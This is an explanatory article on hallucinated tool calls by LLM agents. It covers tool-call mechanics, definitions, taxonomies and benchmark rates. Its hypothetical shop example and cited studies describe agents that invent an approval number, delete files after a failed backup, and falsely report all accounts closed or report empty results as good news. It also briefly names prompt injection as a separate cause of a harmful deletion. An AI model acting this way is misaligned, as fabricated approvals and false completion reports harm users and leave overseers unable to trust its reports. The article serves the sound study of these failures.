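# Hallucinated tool calls by LLM agents

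## How a language model's text becomes an action

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text one fragment at a time by computing what is likely to come next. An LLM agent is such a model running in a loop with other software. The model can request a database query, a command to the operating system or a message to a customer, read what comes back, and continue from there. Each of these requests is a *tool call*. A *hallucinated tool call* is based on something the model made up about its tools, the system it works in or what the user wants. For example, the model may call a function that does not exist or try to refund an order whose number it invented. An agent can also make things up at the end of a run, by reporting an action it never took or a result it never received.

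### One turn of the loop

A language model cannot run anything by itself. *How tool use works*, a page in the AI company Anthropic's developer documentation, explains that the model writes a structured request, other software carries it out, and the model then receives the result. The software around the model is called the *harness*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula agentic LLM = LLM + harness. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines, among other things, what the model sees, which tools it may call, how results return and when the run may stop.

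Suppose a shop uses an agent for customer service, and a customer asks where order 48213 is. The harness sends the model the customer's message together with a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a *schema*, the formal description of the arguments the tool accepts. In the format of Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of a standard for connecting models to outside systems, an order lookup would look like this:

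```json
{"name": "get_order",
 "description": "Look up one order",
 "inputSchema": {"type": "object",
                 "properties": {"order_id": {"type": "string"}},
                 "required": ["order_id"]}}
```

The list reaches the model as text. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that the company's interface inserts tool definitions into the system message, the standing instructions that precede the conversation, in a syntax familiar to the model from training. The model then writes a call:

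```json
{"name": "get_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "48213"}}
```

The harness parses this text, matches the name to a piece of code, runs the code with the argument and adds the output to the conversation. This output is called the *observation*, and might be a line giving the status "shipped" and a date. The model then receives the whole conversation again, including the observation, and either writes another call or answers the customer. The record of all calls, observations and the final answer is called the *trajectory*.

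An agent with wider powers may write SQL, the usual language for querying databases, or a command for the shell, the program through which a user gives an operating system typed instructions:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE shipped_at IS NULL;
```

```sh
rm -r /srv/shop/exports/2025
```

The query counts unshipped orders, and the shell command deletes a directory and everything in it. Each is often passed as a single string inside a JSON call. For example, `execute_sql`, a sample tool in the Model Context Protocol specification, requires a region and a query and declares both as strings. Software can use that schema to reject a call with no query, but not to detect that a query uses the wrong table.

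The order number, the column name and the directory path are all predicted text. The model produces them the same way it produces a sentence about the weather, with no step that checks whether the order, column or directory exists. This was easier to see in older interfaces. Under the format in Anthropic's *Legacy tool use*, to call a function, a model had to write a specially formatted block of XML, a markup language, and the developer's software had to pick it out.

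Text becomes an action only when the harness recognises it as a call. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) found that the model DeepSeek-R1 wrote call syntax into its ordinary message text in an average of 1.8 turns per trial, and none of those calls ran. A harness can also fail and end a run before the tool executes, so the model receives no observation.

### What counts as a hallucination

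According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), the word "hallucination" entered the field through machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Research on summarisation kept that sense, applying the word to anything in a summary that the document does not support, even if it is true. When people began asking models questions without supplying a document, the word also came to cover fluent statements that are factually wrong. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, accordingly separates *factuality* hallucination, which conflicts with facts about the world, from *faithfulness* hallucination, which conflicts with the material the model was given or with its own earlier output. Some researchers would use the word only for faithfulness hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with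 Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) supports this restriction on the grounds that a reader can check an answer against the supplied evidence without the outside authority needed to check it against the facts.

An answer can meet one of the two standards and fail the other. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model receives a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, then answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. This answer is true of the world but contradicts the passage.

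Their remedy is to make the standard explicit. An evaluator names a reference world $W$, which might be a document, a database or the current state of a web page, and a policy $P$ for deciding which source wins when sources conflict. For an input $x$ and a single claim $c$, a truth function $T_{W,P}(x,c)$ returns true, false or unknown. If $C(y)$ is the set of claims that an output $y$ expresses, then $y$ hallucinates exactly when

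$$\exists\, c \in C(y):\quad T_{W,P}(x,c)=\text{false}.$$

This definition also applies to tool calls, because a call implies claims. Liu and colleagues imagine an agent told to click "Submit" on a payment form. The page has buttons with the identifiers `confirm-btn` and `cancel-btn`, but the agent clicks `submit-btn`. The click implies that a button with that identifier exists, and the page's code shows that it does not. The order lookup above likewise implies that a tool named `get_order` exists, that it takes an `order_id`, and that 48213 is the order the customer means.

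A reader can doubt a false sentence before acting on it, but a harness with no approval step runs a valid tool call immediately. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the loop in which an agent acts. At step $t$ the environment is in a true state $s_t$, which the agent cannot observe directly. The agent works from a belief state $b_t$, its current understanding of the environment. It forms a plan from $b_t$ and the goal $g$, $p_t = \Phi(b_t, g)$, and turns the plan into an action, $a_t = E(b_t, p_t)$. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on $s_t$ and $a_t$, and the agent's observation of that state goes into $b_{t+1}$. The agent therefore chooses an action based on its belief, but the action affects the true state. If $b_t$ contains an order that does not belong to this customer, a refund for that order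 changes a real account, and the agent then plans its next step from a belief state that includes the refund's confirmation.

### Visible errors and silent errors

A made-up name may match nothing or happen to match something real. The outcomes differ sharply, as a few hypothetical examples show.

| Text the model writes | Refers to something that does not exist | Refers to something real but wrong |
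|---|---|---|
| JSON call | `find_order`, where the tool is `get_order`: an "unknown tool" error | Another customer's order number: that customer's order comes back |
| SQL query | A column `ship_date` that the table lacks: the database rejects the query | `created_at` in place of `shipped_at`: a plausible wrong count comes back |
| Shell command | A path that is not there: "No such file or directory" | Last year's directory in place of this year's: the command deletes it without a message |

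The cases in the middle column fail visibly. According to Model Context Protocol's *Troubleshooting*, the standard's Python toolkit rejects an unknown tool or a bad argument before running any of the tool's code, and returns an error message so that the model can try again. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* says that Claude, Anthropic's model, will make two or three corrected attempts after an invalid call before apologising to the user. A rejected call takes time but changes nothing in the outside system. However, the model sees the error only if the harness passes it on. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that harnesses pass on errors from inside a tool, such as a date out of range, but makes this optional for protocol errors, such as an unknown tool name.

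The cases in the right-hand column are *silent errors*, in which the call runs without an error message but does or returns the wrong thing. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) similarly defines them for an API (the interface through which one program calls another) as responses that look successful but do not answer the request.

Real services do not always fit the two columns. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, queried a commercial people-search service for the job level `vp` at companies of a certain size and got 28,417 results. When they replaced `vp` with `vice_president`, a term that is not in the service's vocabulary, they got zero results and no error, though by the simple rule the call should have caused one. When they kept `vp` but wrote the size range as `51-200` instead of the expected `51,200`, the service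 ignored the range and returned 160,884 results, exactly as many as with no range.

Li and colleagues then sent deliberately altered values to services from 27 vendors to find out what determines whether a bad value produces an error. When the schema stated the permitted values or format in machine-readable form, a bad value produced an error in 111 of 111 cases. When only a sentence of documentation stated them, the call failed silently in 44 of 61. A reference to something that does not exist therefore fails visibly when software has a list or rule to check it against. The sample is narrow, since it includes only cheap, read-only services that the team reached through a gateway whose operator is affiliated with the team. Still, sampling cannot easily explain so large a contrast, and the mechanism is plain, because the gateway's own validator raised 110 of the 111 errors.

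Agents notice explicit errors more often than plausible wrong results. Kraishan made one call per run go wrong in 24 multi-step tasks and recorded how six models reacted. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials after an explicit error, but in 58.8% after a well-formed wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent or a list with an item missing. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had succeeded, so they probably noticed the wrong value in fewer than 58.8% of trials. Adding a line to the prompt that asked the agent to check each result made no difference in the one pair of models that Kraishan tried it on. The models' calls in this experiment were sound and the faults were in the tools, so the figures are only indirect evidence about hallucinated calls. They may overstate how often agents would notice a problem after a hallucinated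 call, because a wrong result that follows from the model's own false assumption will often agree with that assumption.

An error that an agent doesn't notice can spread to its later steps. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a test of long tasks with many tools, agents reused the bad value in 42.2% of their follow-ups to silent failures and in none of their follow-ups to explicit ones. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) also traces invented final answers to the agent accepting faulty data when it first receives it, before any retry.

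### Wrong calls that are not hallucinations

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for hallucination in agents, distinguishes hallucinated actions from other wrong actions by their cause. A *wrong action* is any action that is incorrect or worse than it should be, such as going to the wrong page. A *hallucinated action* is a wrong action that results from fabricated or misperceived information, such as clicking a button that does not exist. Wrong actions can also come from ignorance of the software, bad planning, or a limit on how much text the model can take in, which cuts off the earlier part of a run.

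One of their cases contains both an ordinary wrong action and a hallucinated one. An agent had to message two colleagues, Mike Chen and Mark Johnson, about their passwords. It made an ordinary error when it issued a malformed click command to switch from Mike's chat to Mark's, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to poor knowledge of web interfaces. The next observation showed that Mike's chat was still open, but the agent carried on as though the switch had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike. Sending that message was a hallucinated action because the observation contradicted the assumption that Mark's chat was open.

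Three other kinds of failure can leave the same damage behind. Suppose an agent deletes a table of old orders.

- It may have read the situation correctly, seen that the table held last year's data, and judged badly that nobody would need it. This is a mistake of judgement.
- A support ticket that the agent read may have contained an attacker's instruction to delete the table. This is *prompt injection*. The instruction really was in the text, so the model did not make it up. Zhang and colleagues treat such attacks as a separate risk and built their tests from situations that arise without an attacker.
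- The agent's instructions may have forbidden deletions, and its written reasoning may show that it took the ban into account and went ahead. This is a knowing violation of a rule.

The deletion is a hallucinated call if the agent assumed the table was empty without checking, or acted on an approval that the user never gave. The database ends up the same in every case, so an investigator has to read the trajectory to find out which occurred.

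Researchers disagree about which agent errors count as hallucinations. Zhang and colleagues include actions that violate the task's constraints, because these are unfaithful to the instructions. Liu and colleagues would classify many of these actions differently. For them, an agent hallucinates when it has a false belief about its environment. If its beliefs are correct but it ignores the goal, they call that a failure to follow instructions. Lin and colleagues use the broadest definition of the three. They include "fictitious or erroneous operations" that arise within the agent itself, which covers much ordinary bad reasoning.

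The search for `vice_president` is a borderline case. Li and colleagues deny that it is a hallucination, because the term was reasonable and the published schema did not rule it out. By Liu and colleagues' test it looks like one, since the call falsely implies that the service recognises the term. These views conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues are addressing where to fix the problem, and they are probably right that the fix belongs in the schema. But the model still supplied the value without taking it from anything it had read, and in that sense the call was hallucinated.

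Applying any of these definitions requires inferring what an agent took to be true, and that inference is unreliable. Zhang and colleagues had a second language model read each agent's written reasoning and action and judge whether the agent had hallucinated. On 160 cases, three judge models matched the human labels 76 to 77 percent of the time. On the cases that people had labelled as hallucinations, they matched 79 to 90 percent of the time.

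## Ways of classifying hallucinated tool calls

Most published classifications sort hallucinated calls by origin. Some go by the part of the call that is wrong, such as the tool's name or an argument, and others by the stage of the agent's work at which the error began. They also differ in what they compare the call with, which Liu and colleagues call the reference world. This may be a list of real APIs, the user's messages, the files on a computer or the correct answer to the task, and an error that does not conflict with it is not counted. Sorting by origin also leaves out what the call acts on, although a wrong argument does more damage in a command that deletes files than in a product search. A second classification, by the channel through which a call takes effect, accounts for this difference.

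### Imagined and missing tools

Early definitions were narrow. *Gorilla* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) counted an answer as a hallucination only if it matched no real API, and classed the wrong use of a real API as an "error". It gave models requests, such as turning recorded speech into text, and asked for a call to a suitable machine-learning API from a public collection. A program parsed each answer into a syntax tree, which represents the structure of the code, and looked for a match in a database of real calls. Without documentation, GPT-4 hallucinated on 36.55 percent of the requests for one collection, TorchHub, and made errors on another 24.7 percent.

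Software can apply this definition without anyone judging what the model meant. But the definition covers only calls to things that do not exist, and the program compared only selected arguments, so it would miss an invented value elsewhere in the call.

*ToolBeHonest* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covers tasks for which the right tool is unavailable. In some of its 700 test items a necessary tool is missing, and in others the available tool has limited functions. The model has to decide whether the task is solvable, plan a solution and work out what is missing. Most errors came from misjudging whether the task was solvable. A model that makes this mistake may then call a real tool with valid arguments, which *Gorilla*'s test would not count as a hallucination.

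### The part of the call that is wrong

*Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides hallucinated calls into selection errors and usage errors, each with two subtypes. The paper also introduces a training method called Relign.

- A *tool type* hallucination is the selection of a tool that does not exist or has nothing to do with the task.
- A *tool timing* hallucination is a selection error in which the model repeats a call with the same input and gets the same output.
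- A *tool format* hallucination is a usage error in the structure of the call, such as invalid JSON, a wrong parameter name, a missing required parameter or a value of the wrong data type.
- A *tool content* hallucination is a usage error in which the model invents the value of a parameter.

This division helps in choosing a detector. Fixed rules can find format errors, but a person or a model has to judge whether a tool suits the task and whether a value has a source. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge. They told it to treat a value that only the user could supply, such as a flight number, as invented unless it appeared in the conversation, and to accept a value that the agent could infer, such as a search keyword. When people checked 150 of these judgements, they agreed with 139, or 92.7 percent.

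A hallucinated tool call can contain a content error that no format rule would catch. In one test case, a user wanted to download the translated document "for the job in the project" without naming either one. The agent looked up a project called `project123` and then a job called `job123`. The test's tool service replied as though both existed, and the agent told the user that it had retrieved them.

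It is doubtful that format errors belong in the list. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) leaves them out, and the distinction between hallucinated and merely wrong actions better supports that choice. If a user asks for something to happen tomorrow and the agent writes `tomorrow` where the schema requires a date such as `2027-03-26`, the agent has the right day but the wrong format. A made-up parameter name is different, because the call then uses a parameter that the tool doesn't have.

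*ToolScan*, a finer classification from 2024 that *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises, has separate categories for wrong argument names, types and values. It also has a category for making too few calls, which Xu and colleagues' classification lacks.

Their measure of frequency has the same limit. For a task with $N_{\text{total}}$ calls, of which $N_{\text{hallucination}}$ are hallucinated, the rate is

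$$H_{\text{sample}} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{N_{\text{hallucination}}}{N_{\text{total}}} & \text{if } N_{\text{total}} > 0,\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The overall rate is the average of $H_{\text{sample}}$ over all tasks. Suppose an agent makes ten calls on one task, one of them hallucinated, then a single hallucinated call on another task, and no calls on a third. The overall rate is

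$$\frac{0.1 + 1 + 0}{3} \approx 36.7\%.$$

Pooling the calls would give 2 out of 11, or 18.2 percent, and counting tasks with at least one hallucinated call would give 2 out of 3, or 66.7 percent. The average gives every task equal weight, so a long task with many sound calls does not outweigh a short one with errors. But the third task scores zero even if the agent made up the answer instead of calling the tools.

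### The stage at which the error began

Lin and colleagues sort hallucinations by the module of the agent in which they arise, and distinguish five kinds:

- *Reasoning* hallucinations are plans that look plausible but rest on a misread goal, a bad division into subtasks or wrong information about the objects involved.
- *Execution* hallucinations arise when the agent turns a plan into a tool call.
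- *Perception* hallucinations are observations that misrepresent the environment, for instance because a camera is faulty.
- *Memory* hallucinations come from retrieving irrelevant or non-existent memories, or from changing stored ones incorrectly.
- *Communication* hallucinations are false or misleading messages between agents that work together.

The execution stage matters most for tool calls. Lin and colleagues break the step from belief and plan to action, $a_t = E(b_t, p_t)$, into smaller ones. When the full set of tools $\mathcal{T}$ is large, a retrieval step first narrows it to a list of candidates. The agent selects a tool $T_s$ from the list, then fills in its parameters:

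$$\mathcal{T}_{\text{cand}} = \text{Retr}(b_t, p_t, \mathcal{T}), \qquad T_s = \text{Select}(b_t, p_t, \mathcal{T}_{\text{cand}}), \qquad a_t = \text{Call}(b_t, p_t, T_s).$$

The equations show how one error leads to another. If retrieval leaves out the right tool, the agent cannot select it. If the agent selects the wrong tool, even accurate values go into the wrong call. Because $b_t$ and $p_t$ appear in every step, a false belief can corrupt the choice of tool, its arguments or both.

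Lin and colleagues name four causes of execution hallucinations. The tool's documentation may be incomplete, inaccurate, redundant or inconsistent in form. The model may have a shallow grasp of how tools work, for example when one call needs the output of another. The tool may have changed since the model was trained, so the model calls an outdated version. And the agent may not recognise that it cannot carry out its plan, because no suitable tool exists or because the plan lacks information that a parameter requires. These causes overlap. For example, a description that nobody updated after the tool changed is both a documentation fault and a failure to keep up with the change. The list is still useful because each cause points to a different repair, such as rewriting a description or teaching the model to ask for missing information.

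The definition of execution hallucinations does not match its two subtypes, however. It describes an agent that claims to have completed steps it never performed, while the subtypes concern wrong tools and wrong parameters. A false claim of completion therefore fits neither subtype. It does not count as a communication hallucination either, since that category covers only messages between agents.

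*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang et al.) sorts hallucinated actions by what they contradict: the task's instructions, the history of the run or the current observation. An investigator can support such a label by pointing to a passage in the trajectory. Sorting errors by the module that failed is more speculative, because it is harder to show that an error arose in an agent's "memory" rather than its "reasoning" when one model does both jobs.

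Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built the categories in *AgentHallu* from 140 recorded runs. They labelled the faulty behaviour in each run and merged the labels into five categories with 14 subcategories.

| Category | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Planning | Introducing false facts; setting subgoals that do not fit the task |
| Retrieval | Searching for the wrong thing; finding incorrect material; misrepresenting material in a summary |
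| Reasoning | Wrong inferences in factual, mathematical, scientific or general matters |
| Human interaction | Incorrect messages that come from the user |
| Tool use | Omitting a necessary call; giving wrong arguments; making parallel calls that conflict; calling an irrelevant or incorrect tool |

*AgentHallu* defines hallucination by the outcome. A trajectory $\tau$ is hallucinated if its answer $y(\tau)$ differs from the correct answer $y^{\text{gt}}$. To find the step responsible, imagine replacing step $t$ with a correct one and letting the agent continue from there, which gives a new trajectory $\tau^{(t)}$. The responsible step is the earliest one whose correction would lead to the right answer:

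$$t^* = \min\{\,t : y(\tau) \neq y^{\text{gt}} \text{ and } y(\tau^{(t)}) = y^{\text{gt}}\,\}.$$

This definition suits the diagnosis of failed runs because it separates the original error from those that follow from it. As a definition of hallucination, it is too wide because it includes arithmetic slips and the user's mistakes, and too narrow because it leaves out an invented tool name if the agent reads the error message and recovers. Liu, Yang and colleagues narrowed the collection further by removing runs that ended without a task-completing answer.

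The categories are also hard to apply. Before discussing their disagreements, the annotators agreed on whether a run was hallucinated in 98.9 percent of cases, but agreed on the category in only 81.9 percent and on the step in 77.9 percent. Agreement on whether a run was hallucinated was high partly because the annotators could compare the answer with a known solution, while assigning a cause took interpretation.

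### False preconditions

Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, use a logical definition that needs no theory of where the error arose. They treat the claims that a call implies, such as the existence of a file it reads, as conditions that must hold before it runs. Let $s$ be the state of the environment just before the call $a$ would run, and $\phi(a)$ the set of conditions that $a$ presupposes. A probe $\psi(p,s)$ reports whether condition $p$ holds in state $s$. The set of violated conditions is

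$$H(a,s) = \{\,p \mid p \in \phi(a),\ \psi(p,s) = \text{false}\,\},$$

and the call is hallucinated if $H(a,s) \neq \emptyset$, that is, if at least one condition is false.

In one of their examples, an agent tries to import `env` from a module that exports only `Env`. The condition "the module defines `env`" is false, so $H(a,s)$ contains it. The same call would be sound if the module defined `env`. Whether a call is hallucinated therefore depends on the environment as well as the text of the call.

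Shan and colleagues group the conditions by subject: files and directories, Python modules and packages, tool schemas, and the software that runs commands. The first two groups accounted for more than 85 percent of the hallucinated calls the researchers confirmed in real runs by coding agents. Because these conditions are concrete, a program can check them before the call runs and report to the agent which one failed.

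The formula is general, but listing $\phi(a)$ is difficult. A program can extract the path from a deletion command and check that it exists, but it cannot extract the agent's unstated belief that the directory holds only old files. Shan and colleagues found their examples by searching for execution failures and rejected commands, and they exclude calls that run successfully but fail the task. Their results therefore leave out most silent errors.

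An invented path also passes Shan and colleagues' test if it happens to exist, because no condition is false. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh instead compare the call with the conversation rather than the environment. If a user says only "I want to fly to Sydney" and the agent fills in a departure date, they count the date as hallucinated even when it is the one the user had in mind. Their standard suits actions that need the user's consent, since correctly guessing what someone wants is not the same as having permission. Shan and colleagues' test is more practical for a coding agent looking for a file, where a correct guess does no harm.

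### The channel through which a call takes effect

An agent's text can take effect through four main channels: a database query, a shell command, a call to some other API, or a message to a person. The channel determines what can stop a mistake. A database checks table and column names against its schema. A shell runs almost any well-formed command the account has permission to run. Other APIs enforce whatever rules their owners wrote. A message to a person has no such check, so the reader has to notice the error.

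Errors in this last channel have their own classifications. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of answers that models gave after using tools, distinguishes four types: contradicting a value that the tool returned, adding unsupported content, omitting information that the user needed, and referring to an action that no available tool can perform, such as offering to book a table when the agent has no booking tool.

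Mistakes made through the same channel can differ in seriousness, because SQL can count rows or delete them. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) instead classifies tools by effect. A *pure* tool computes a result from its arguments alone. A *read* tool looks at outside data, a *write* tool changes it in a way that someone can correct later, and a *destructive* tool does something irreversible. The line between write and destructive tools depends on the consequences of the call. Sending an email only adds an item to a mailbox, but it counts as destructive because the recipients will have read it. *POLAR* (2026), which describes a safety gate for agents, similarly sorts user requests by whether they need only a text answer, need read-only calls or change something.

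Effect labels work well for tools with a single function, such as `get_order`. They work less well for a tool that accepts any SQL query or shell command, because its effect depends on the string the model writes. A census of 98,291 registered tools, cited by Kovalenko and Redchych, found that effect labels were common but too coarse to show what a given call would do. Channel and effect are therefore best recorded separately for each call, because the channel shows which software could have checked the call and the effect shows what consequences it could have had.

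### Origin and channel combined

Suppose a shop's agent has tools to run SQL queries and shell commands, close an account and send email. A user asks it to close the accounts of customers inactive since 2024, which at this shop means customers whose last order was before 2025. Shop policy is to back up these customers' uploaded files and then delete the originals. The table gives examples of errors the agent could make, with the five discussed below in bold.

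| Origin of the error | Database query | Shell command | Other API call | Words to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the request | Selects customers by the date they joined | Deletes invoices as well as uploads | Deletes accounts instead of closing them | Tells customers that they asked for the closure |
| Choosing the tool | Queries the test database instead of the live one | Runs a script that does not exist | **Calls `bulk_close_accounts`, which does not exist** | Offers to restore accounts, with no tool for it |
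| Filling in the call | **Filters on `updated_at` instead of `last_order_at`** | Names another customer's directory | **Invents an approval number** | Writes to an invented email address |
| Reading the results | Repeats a query that has already succeeded | **Deletes files after their backup failed** | Closes an account despite seeing a recent order | Quotes a balance that differs from the one returned |
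| Reporting the outcome | Records an open account as closed | Writes "backup complete" to a log after a failure | Marks the support ticket as resolved | **Says that every account is closed** |

The agent first calls an *invented tool*, `bulk_close_accounts`. The shop offers only `close_account`, which handles one customer at a time, so the harness returns an error and nothing changes.

It then writes the *wrong query* to find the customers:

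```sql
SELECT id FROM customers WHERE updated_at < '2025-01-01';
```

The column exists, so the query runs without an error and returns 449 customers. But `updated_at` records when a customer's contact details last changed, so the list includes people who order every week but haven't changed their details recently.

The tool for closing accounts requires a manager's approval number. Nobody has given the agent one, so it supplies an *invented argument*, `APR-2025-014`. A service that looked the number up in a list of approvals would reject the call, but this one checks only that the value is a string. It closes 412 accounts and refuses to close the other 37 because they have unpaid balances.

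Next come the files. The agent runs a backup, and the shell replies "No space left on device". The agent carries on as though the backup had worked and issues the *wrong command*:

```sh
rm -r /srv/shop/uploads/closed
```

The path is correct and the deletion is part of the task. The error is the agent's belief that a copy exists, which the previous observation contradicts.

Finally, the agent gives the *false "done"* by telling the user that it has closed all 449 accounts. Reporting 412 closures and 37 refusals would have made that statement accurate but would not have undone the damage, because the list was wrong. The query only read data, but it led the shop to close active customers' accounts through a different channel. An incident record should therefore note both the channel where the error entered and the channel where it did harm.

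Applying the published definitions to these five errors gives quite different verdicts:

| Error | Xu and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Shan and colleagues | *AgentHallu* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented tool | Tool type | Tool selection | Hallucinated | Not counted if the agent recovers and the outcome is right |
| Wrong query | Probably none, since the date follows from the request | Reasoning or tool calling | Not hallucinated, since the query runs | Retrieval or tool use |
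| Invented approval number | Tool content | Tool calling | Hallucinated only if the check covers approvals | Tool use |
| Deletion after a failed backup | Tool timing, if this includes premature calls | Perception or reasoning | Not hallucinated, since the path exists | Reasoning |
| False "done" | None, since no call is wrong | Execution, but neither subtype | None, since there is no call | Retrieval, as a misleading summary |

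Only the invented tool, the least harmful of the five, has a clear label in the three schemes that classify individual errors. Their labels are most consistent when software can check a name against a list, and they differ for the query and the deletion, which do the most damage.

### Errors that fit no category, or two

Schemes that classify only calls miss errors that the agent makes afterward. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) isolates the case in which the model writes a proper call, the call reaches the right tool, and the tool returns nothing usable. If the model then invents a value, the error is in the answer, and there is no faulty call to classify. A classification therefore also needs a category for errors in reading or reporting results.

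Omitted calls are another gap. *AgentHallu* and *ToolScan* have categories for them, but the formulas of Xu and colleagues and Shan and colleagues can evaluate only calls that the agent makes. An agent would pass both tests if it skipped the check for unpaid balances in a shop whose service does not enforce one.

Other events fit two categories. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) reports one from the development of a system for analysing factory data. A user asked about defects at the "bonding station", and the agent called the tool with a plausible identifier it had made up for the station. The query matched no rows. The agent took this to mean that there had been no failures and told the user that quality at the station was excellent. The event therefore included both an invented argument and a false report. The earliest-step rule from *AgentHallu* would assign the whole event to the argument.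 That makes sense for finding the root cause, but it hides a second fault, since the agent could have stopped the error by questioning the empty result.

Ambiguous requests cause a similar problem. If a shop has not defined "inactive since 2024", an agent might choose the cutoff date 1 January 2024 without asking. An evaluator could label this a misunderstanding of the request, based on the agent's plan, or an invented argument, based on the query, and both labels are valid. To count errors, an evaluator can adopt a rule such as "use the earliest false assumption", provided that everyone labelling the data follows it. Recording both labels is better for repairing an agent.

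### Why rates under different definitions do not compare

Two hallucination rates are comparable only if they use the same definition and unit of counting, and were measured on a similar mix of tasks with a similar harness. Published rates often differ in all four.

The definition of hallucination can greatly change the measured rate. Patil and colleagues counted only calls to imagined APIs, which gave GPT-4 a rate of 36.55 percent on TorchHub. If they had also counted wrong uses of real APIs, the rate for the same answers would have been 61.25 percent.

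The hallucination rate also depends on whether claims or answers are counted. *AgenticFinBench* (2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on financial questions. Between 0.03 and 2.38 percent of claims were hallucinated, but between 0.9 and 47.0 percent of answers contained at least one hallucination. The rates differ because each answer contains many claims. If each answer makes 30 claims, and each claim independently has a 2 percent chance of being hallucinated, about 45 percent of answers ($1 - 0.98^{30}$) will contain at least one hallucination.

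Some error rates cover only some of the calls. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) calculates its rate of usage errors only over requests for which the model chose the right tool. Suppose a model chooses the wrong tool for 20 of 100 requests and gets the arguments wrong in 20 of the remaining 80. Its usage error rate is 25 percent, and its overall error rate is 40 percent. If it chose the wrong tool more often, its usage error rate could fall even as the model became less reliable, because difficult requests would be excluded from the calculation.

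The measured hallucination rate can depend more on the tasks than on the model. Xu and colleagues measured a rate of 50.8 percent for LLaMA 3.1 on their own benchmark, but 7.8 to 11.7 percent on *Gorilla*'s collection of APIs. In their benchmark, 610 of the 958 tasks are unsolvable as given, because a needed detail is missing or the tools do not match the request. In *Gorilla*'s collection, every request has a matching API, and the rate there probably also follows the narrower definition. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) uses only impossible requests, such as a question about the weather when the sole tool is a calculator. Its rates measure how often a model fails to decline when it should, so they do not show how often ordinary calls go wrong.

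The same model can score differently on the same tasks in a different harness. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-14B issued tool calls in 61 percent of runs when it had to write them in a text format, and in 93.5 percent when it used its built-in calling format. Among the study's 13 models, those that more often finished without a tool call also fabricated more results.

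## Calls to the wrong tool and invented arguments

The harness gives an agent a list of tools, but the model learned to write tool calls from text about other tools. It may therefore call a tool by a name that was common in training but is not on the list. It may also call a listed tool that cannot do the job, or make up a value for a required argument when it hasn't been given one.

### Habits about tool names

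Suppose a bank's agent has a tool named `fx_historical_lookup`, described as returning the exchange rate between two currencies on a given date. A user asks for the euro-dollar rate on 1 January 2022. If the model's training data included many currency tools with names like `get_rate`, the model may call `get_rate`, even though the agent has no tool by that name.

*Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* measures habits of this kind by removing the tool list. The researchers gave six open models 300 requests from three public collections and sampled ten calls for each request. A model with no habit should name many different tools across its ten calls. The strength of the habit for a request is the share of the ten calls that name the most common tool, so if seven name `get_rate`, the strength is 0.7.

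On average, models wrote the same tool name in 61% (Mistral-7B) to 78% (Qwen-3.5-27B) of attempts. For arguments, the researchers supplied the tool's name without its schema and measured how far the argument names in each attempt overlapped with the model's most frequent set, which averaged 0.57 to 0.71. In each model family, the larger model was more consistent.

A habit does no harm when the right tool has the expected name. To test what happens when the name differs, the researchers ran each request with two tool lists, one containing the model's preferred tool and the other an equivalent tool with a different name and a reworded description. They sorted the requests into five equal groups by strength of habit. With the preferred tool on the list, LLaMA-3.1-8B chose wrongly about 5 to 6 percent of the time in every group. With the equivalent tool, it chose wrongly 18.3 percent of the time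 in the group with the weakest habits and 79.0 percent in the group with the strongest. Harder requests don't explain this difference, since the strong-habit requests caused few errors when the preferred tool was listed. Each group had only about 60 requests, but the error rate with the equivalent tool rose from group to group in all six models.

Argument names followed the same pattern. When the schema used unfamiliar names, LLaMA-3.1-8B wrote names the schema didn't define in 8.4 percent of calls in the weakest group and 35.0 percent in the strongest. Errors in argument values rose much less, from 7.8 to 16.2 percent. Habit therefore explains invented argument names better than invented values.

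A larger experiment used about 1,000 requests and changed one feature of the tool list at a time. The correct tool was always available and accurately described. The table gives the percentage of requests for which the model chose a wrong or non-existent tool.

| Tool list | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-9B | Four recent strong models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.7 | 19.4 | 3.9–8.6 |
| Correct tool renamed | 50.4 | 47.5 | 19.6–31.4 |
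| Correct tool's description reworded | 31.5 | 29.3 | 9.1–14.6 |
| Tools with similar names added | 38.0 | 36.0 | 13.6–20.3 |

The four recent models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, made far fewer errors than the small models. However, renaming multiplied their error rates by roughly four to five, compared with a little over two for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The error rate of GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of the four, rose from 3.9 to 19.6 percent. Strong models' accuracy on standard tests thus appears to depend partly on familiar names.

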